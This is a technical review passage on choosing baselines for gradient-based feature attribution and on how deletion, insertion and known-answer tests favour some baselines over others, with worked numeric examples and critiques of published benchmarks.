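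FRInGe adds up gradients along the images it passes through. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the first and last images, even if the last image's probabilities aren't quite equal. FRInGe can also use a contrastive target, such as a tie between two classes. On six ImageNet networks, it clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. But it uses a single path instead of a baseline distribution, and the path's end point depends on settings such as the step size and the penalties that keep the image smooth.

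### The nearest point on the decision boundary

With two classes, the decision boundary is where the model assigns both the same probability. Morasso and colleagues search for baselines there by starting from an example and moving it towards randomly chosen examples of the class to which the model currently assigns the lower probability. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5.

If the baseline is the nearest boundary point, as they recommend, a linear model's attributions lose most of the information about the individual case. The shortest path to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient $w_i$. The feature's attribution is its coefficient times that change, so it is proportional to $w_i^2$ whatever the input is.

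In the bank's model, the coefficients are 1 for income and $-2$ for debt, so debt gets four fifths of the total for every applicant. The point on the boundary nearest to the rejected applicant has an income of 43 and a debt of 9, which gives attributions of $-3$ for income and $-12$ for debt. Even an applicant with a tiny income and hardly any debt would learn that debt was the main reason. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands would change which point is nearest, and therefore the shares.

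Other work uses the decision boundary for Shapley values. In his companion paper on Shapley backgrounds, Hentschel describes a method by Izzo and colleagues that searches for a single boundary point along a line of candidates. This works for two classes, where there is one condition to meet, but ten classes give nine conditions, and one adjustable number usually can't satisfy them all. Albini and colleagues use a set of generated counterfactuals near the boundary, so their method needs a generator that produces realistic examples.

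### Weighting baselines by the explanations they give

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, keep a mixed set of baselines but give more weight to those that seem to produce better explanations. They later renamed the method Weighted Integrated Gradients. For each baseline, it does the following:

1. Compute integrated gradients and rank the features.
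2. Mask the features in that order, for example by setting them to zero, until the model's output falls to a chosen fraction of its original value.
3. Count the masked features and weight the baseline by 1 divided by that count.

If one baseline needs 10 masked pixels and another needs 40, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A binary search finds each count with few model calls, but it relies on the output always falling as more features are masked. This isn't true if some features count against the predicted class.

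Tran and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 35% over expected gradients on their main measures, but how meaningful these gains are depends on the measure. The weighting score is an ablation test, which replaces features in order of importance and records the output. Any other ablation test on the same input would therefore favor the method, because it measures something close to what the method selected for. A fairer test would avoid masking and use data whose relevant features are known in advance.

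The score also depends on masking features, so someone still has to choose a value to represent a missing feature before the method can rank the baselines. The score was meant to settle that choice. If the mask is black, a baseline close to black may get a high weight because it resembles the mask.

Tran and colleagues criticise expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally significant. For contrastive questions, this equal treatment is intended. A comparison with accepted applicants should include all of them, even those who make the explanation less tidy. Giving those applicants less weight changes the comparison group, and changes it differently for each input being explained.

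### Objections to neutral outputs

An informative input can still produce a neutral output if strong effects cancel. For example, a large house in a cheap area and a small one in an expensive area can both have an average predicted price. Inputs found by optimisation may also not resemble anything in the data. Hentschel avoids this second problem by using only observed examples. Effects can still cancel in those examples, although averaging over many examples with different cancelling effects reduces the influence of this problem. There may also be few neutral examples, as with the digits.

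Neutral baselines also depend on the model being explained. If a hospital retrains its model every month, the set of patients with a neutral prediction changes each time. A patient's attributions can then change because the comparison group is different, as well as because the model treats the patient differently. Using training data or a fixed group of healthy patients would keep the baselines the same. But dependence on the model is unavoidable when the question is about that model's neutral prediction, and it is acceptable if the user isn't comparing models.

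*Canonical Integrated Gradients* computes a classifier's neutral prediction from its mean probabilities, but in the companion paper Hentschel uses the mean logits. This choice can change whether a prediction counts as above or below neutral. Suppose a model gives 90% of patients a risk of 1% and the other 10% a risk of 91%. The mean probability is 10%, while the mean logit corresponds to a probability of 2%. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% is therefore below neutral by the first definition and above it by the second.

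Fixing the neutral prediction determines only the sum of the attributions. In the running example, the baselines $(1, 2)$ and $(4, 0.5)$ both have the neutral output of 2. At $(3, 1)$, integrated gradients gives $(3, -2)$ with the first baseline and $(-0.75, 1.75)$ with the second.

CIG averages over neutral inputs in proportion to how common they are. That works for an estimate, but an auditor may want to see one actual reference case. For this, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the mean of the data, but warns that it may lie where there are few examples. The companion paper compares baselines for the function $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$. With one constructed neutral point in a sparse region as the baseline, the attributions averaged 1.68 for $x_1$ and $-1.62$ for $x_2$. With 101 observed examples near the level set as baselines, they averaged 0.62 and $-0.56$.

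## What tests of baseline distributions have shown

Using training data, noise, blurred copies or neutral inputs as baselines can give different attributions for the same prediction, so researchers have run experiments to find out which baselines work best. There is no ground-truth attribution to compare the results with, as Sarpong and Commey point out, so most studies use an ablation test.

### How an ablation test works

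The most common version is the deletion test:

1. Rank the features of one input from the largest attribution to the smallest.
2. Replace the top few with values that stand for their absence.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original value is left.
5. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

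A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a small area is better. The insertion test instead starts with every feature replaced and restores the original values in order of importance, so a large area is better.

Step 2 brings back the baseline problem, because whoever runs the test has to decide what a missing feature looks like. The test then favours attributions based on the same choice.

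Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(4, 3)$, and suppose the features average 3 and 1 in the training data. Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline gives $(4, 3)$ and ranks $x_1$ first. Expected gradients gives $(1, 2)$ and ranks $x_2$ first. The output starts at 7:

| Replacement value | Output after replacing $x_1$ | Output after replacing $x_2$ | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
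| Zero | 3 | 4 | Integrated gradients |
| Training mean | 6 | 5 | Expected gradients |

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the integrated gradients attribution from the baseline $r$. If the replacement values are drawn at random from $Q$, the average fall is the expected gradients attribution. Ranking features from largest fall to smallest gives the best possible score, so no method can outscore the one whose baselines match the replacement values. These equalities do not hold exactly in general for neural networks, but the same bias can still affect the result.

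### Eighteen metrics on one dataset

The original evidence that expected gradients beats integrated gradients is a benchmark in the 2019 paper *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Erion and colleagues reused the synthetic data from their convergence check, which has 60 features and a linear target. They trained on 900 rows and scored the attributions on 100.

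All 18 metrics are ablation tests from the SHAP package. They either keep or remove the top-ranked features, rank them by positive, negative or absolute attribution, and replace features with the mean, a resampled value or an imputed value (one estimated from the other features). That makes $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ combinations, and higher is better on all of them. Five of the 18 show the pattern:

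| Metric | Expected gradients | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep positive, mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove negative, mean | 3.759 | 3.687 | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Remove positive, imputed | 3.525 | 3.365 | −0.020 | −0.106 |
| Keep absolute, imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove absolute, imputed | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

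Expected gradients came first on 17 of 18 metrics, and integrated gradients was ahead by 0.001 on the other. Most of the leads were around 2%, and the largest was 7%.

Erion and colleagues call the advantage significant, with $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$. This is the probability of getting 17 or more heads in 18 independent tosses of a fair coin:

$$\frac{18 + 1}{2^{18}} = \frac{19}{262{,}144} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

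But the 18 metrics aren't independent, because they all use the same dataset and many measure nearly the same thing. In a linear model, for instance, replacing a feature with its mean has the same average effect as replacing it with a resampled value. Keeping the most positive features also means masking the most negative ones first, which is why the first two rows of the table are so similar. If the 18 metrics carried only as much information as four independent ones, and expected gradients led on all four, the probability would be 1 in 16. The calculation also gives a lead of 0.001 the same weight as one of 0.160.

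The linear target makes the methods even harder to tell apart. For a linear model, expected gradients equals integrated gradients from the mean baseline. These features have a mean of zero, so the usual all-zero baseline is almost exactly the mean. If the model had learned the target perfectly and integrated gradients used the all-zero baseline, the exact attributions would be nearly identical, and sampling error from 200 draws would tend to make expected gradients score slightly worse. The small lead of expected gradients may therefore come from curvature in the trained model or from a different baseline for integrated gradients.

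Twelve of the metrics replace features with the mean or with resampled values, which suits expected gradients because it draws its baselines from the data. This can't fully explain the method's leads, because the largest are on metrics that use imputed values.

Erion and colleagues also ran the 18 metrics on a second dataset, with 60 independent features. Expected gradients was best or tied for best on every metric. But that target was also linear, so the second test has the same weakness as the first.

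### Photographs

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels and colleagues ran ablation tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They computed attributions with each of their baselines, replaced the top-ranked pixels with either a mean value or the matching pixels of a blurred copy, and tracked the network's output for the correct class.

Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. That test used the same blur width for the baseline and the replacement, so the attributions measured the change from the same image that supplied the replacement pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected this kind of bias. They asked whether uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training data would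 do better if it replaced them with pixels from another photograph, but left both experiments to future work.

Replacing single pixels may also remove little information, because a pixel's neighbours reveal roughly what it was. A second test therefore replaced a whole box around the centre of mass of the attribution map. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This test had little chance of distinguishing the baselines, because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph, as is the centre of mass of random noise.

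Sturmfels and colleagues list several reasons not to use these results to choose a best method. They used 500 samples for every method, although distributions need more samples than constant baselines. They chose the blur width and noise level somewhat arbitrarily. The altered photographs are also unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the output may show only that the network handles unfamiliar images badly.

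One proposed remedy is to alter the training images in the same way and retrain the network on them. But if two features are nearly identical and the original network uses only the first, a network retrained without the first can use the second and be just as accurate. An attribution that correctly gave all the credit to the first feature would then get a bad score.

### Tables of data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and its recall (the share of actual positives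 it finds).

Four baselines did well in most cases: a constant, a blurred row, Gaussian noise around the input, and an "expectation" baseline computed from a random sample of training rows. Uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did no better than a random control. Uniform noise had been among the best baselines for photographs, but Haug and colleagues suggest that it fits mixed tabular data poorly and produces rows unlike any real ones.

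The study didn't test expected gradients. The closest method it tested was integrated gradients with the expectation baseline, which averages the training rows into a single baseline instead of averaging the attributions computed with each row as the baseline.

Some of the agreement between baselines follows from how Haug and colleagues prepared the data. They rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a constant baseline of zero is the same as the mean and should perform about as well as the expectation baseline.

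Gaussian noise may succeed as a baseline because a small number of draws ranks features mainly by how steeply the model's output changes with them, and a test that masks features with noise may score that ranking highly. This is more likely than the explanation given for the result, which is that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution and so the noise resembles the data, because the noise is centred on the row being explained and not on the data.

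Haug and colleagues found no baseline that was best in every experiment. On the fraud data, where 99.8% of cases belonged to one class, all the baselines scored equally well. The researchers warn that ablation tests ignore interactions between features, and they don't claim that their findings apply beyond these experiments.

### Does expected gradients overstate the background?

*Local Path Integration for Attribution*, a 2023 conference paper by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, claimed that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background in photographs. Their alternative, local path integration, sorts the training images into groups for which the network gives similar outputs, then draws baselines only from the group that contains the image being explained.

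The evidence for the claim about backgrounds is a few example maps. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much attribution fell on the background across many images. They also used only 20 draws per image for expected gradients, so some of the attribution in the background may be sampling error. Highlighting the background can also be correct, for example when a network recognises boats partly by the water around them.

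Their ablation scores come from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks:

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Insertion, ResNet-34 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Deletion, ResNet-34 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
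| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Expected gradients beats integrated gradients in all four columns. The comparison uses real networks and many more examples than the 2019 benchmark. Local path integration does slightly better than expected gradients, although its lead on deletion is at most 0.005.

In the last column, integrated gradients unexpectedly does worse than a random ranking, and the plain gradient does far better than every other method, although saturation should put it at a disadvantage. These results contradict Yang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently outperforms the others. They also cast doubt on whether deletion scores for this network measure what they should.

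Expected gradients performed better with more draws. Yang and colleagues think this is because a larger sample is more likely to include baselines that resemble the input. But more draws also reduce sampling error, which could produce the same improvement. Local path integration did better with 5 draws than expected gradients did with 20, which may be partly because taking all its baselines from one group lowers the variance.

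### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much an ablation test depends on the replacement value. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then repeated the ranking with 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of the original's frequency content.

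The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement, on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues point out that an evaluator could choose a replacement to favour a particular method, such as integrated gradients.

They also prove that the best method can change even for a linear model. If the test replaces features with zero, integrated gradients is among the optimal methods. If it adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 instead, the optimal methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only the slopes. The reason is that adding this noise to a feature changes the output by half its coefficient on average, whatever the feature's value was. (The average change is positive for a positive coefficient, so strictly the output falls fastest if the features with the most negative coefficients go first. Either way, the input's values no longer affect the ranking.)

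Insertion scores gave a much more stable ranking than deletion scores across 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is unlike anything in the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images still far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. The insertion test therefore rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

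A good replacement should remove information without making the image too strange. Picard and colleagues measured the removal of information by the fall in the network's output scores, and strangeness by how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class when replacement pixels filled the whole image.

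Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes.

One proposed replacement is an image optimised for each network until the layer before the last outputs only zeros. It gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the data. But because it is chosen using the model's response, it may favour attributions that use a similar baseline. Choosing the replacement more carefully can make the altered images less strange, but the test will still favour some ideas of what counts as a missing feature over others.

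### Tests with a known answer

The comparisons up to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because their image networks date from 2016 or earlier. More recent work has tried to avoid ablation by using models whose inner workings are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand and paired each network with synthetic data. They argue that synthetic data alone isn't enough, because a trained model may solve the task without using the rule that generated the data.

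Knowing the model doesn't settle the choice of baseline. One XAI-Units test uses features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as a patient's heart rate. Lee and colleagues want such a zero to receive a nonzero attribution. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline must fail this test. Expected gradients can pass it if the baselines include patients with nonzero heart rates. This is a good reason to prefer expected gradients for such data, but the test only reflects its designers' decision that zero doesn't mean absence.

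Another test uses features that add the same amount to the score of every class and so have no effect on the probabilities. Their attributions for a class probability should be zero, whatever the baseline. Integrated gradients and expected gradients both pass with any baseline, so the test can't help choose one, though it can catch other methods' mistakes.

An earlier example with a known answer does distinguish the two methods. Sturmfels and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the class, from black for 0 to white for 9. They trained a network to over 99% accuracy and confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner by removing that patch. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector traced the digits, which looked more convincing but was wrong. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the corner no attribution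 for any image of a 0, because the corner is black in both the image and the baseline.

Some studies judge attribution maps by how well they match outlines drawn by people. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* scores GradientShap, integrated gradients and three other methods this way, using outlines of animals or diseased areas. It covers 11 networks and three sets of images, and its main finding is that larger networks usually don't give maps that match the outlines better.

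This kind of test needs no replacement value, but it assumes that the network uses the outlined region. Some of the networks predicted well even though their maps hardly overlapped with the outlines. Either the attributions were wrong or the networks used something else in the images, and the scores alone can't show which. A random ranking would also place very different shares of its top pixels inside the outlines depending on the dataset, because the outlines cover 30% of an average pet photograph but only 1.4% of an X-ray showing a collapsed lung.

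In these comparisons, the baseline isn't always clear from a method's name. The study of network size rescales brightness so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 1, which makes an all-zero baseline mid-grey instead of black. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares its weighting method with expected gradients using a set of baselines made up of black, white, two average colours taken from the explained image, and random noise, so it doesn't test baselines drawn from training photographs.

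### Language models

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares GradientShap with other methods on six language models. Its measures include a deletion test, but it uses only seven prompts. Even if two methods were equally good, a given one would win on at least six of seven independent prompts about 6% of the time. Testing six models on the same prompts adds less evidence than testing on new prompts would.

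Evaluators also have to decide whether to remove a word by deleting it, masking it or replacing it with another. *ICE* (2026) finds that faithfulness results depend on this choice in all the languages it tests. The ranking of attribution methods can also change between settings. Gradient attributions beat attention scores by 73.4% to 59.6% for one model in French, but lost by 80.4% to 82.7% for another in German. The choice of method mattered less for long texts, changing the results by less than 2.1% on full film reviews, compared with 11.8% on single sentences.

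Some tests partially remove words, keeping more of those with high attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that this can be unfair to methods whose scores are low on average. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.3, the test may keep about 80% of the text for the first and 30% for the second. The first could then preserve the model's output better even if it ranked the words worse. The paper corrects these tests by controlling how much of the text remains.

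A fair comparison also requires that all methods explain the same output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for classifiers that use 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activations into simpler parts. For its linear classifier, it uses exact SHAP values of the log odds. Expected gradients with the same background set would converge to these values because the model is linear.

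The paper ranks the features by averaging these signed values over 2,000 examples. For a linear model, each feature's average is its coefficient times the difference between its mean in the examples and its mean in the background set. If both sets are random samples of the same data, every average will be close to zero, and the ranking will mostly reflect sampling error. Averaging absolute values prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, but loses the direction of each feature's effect.
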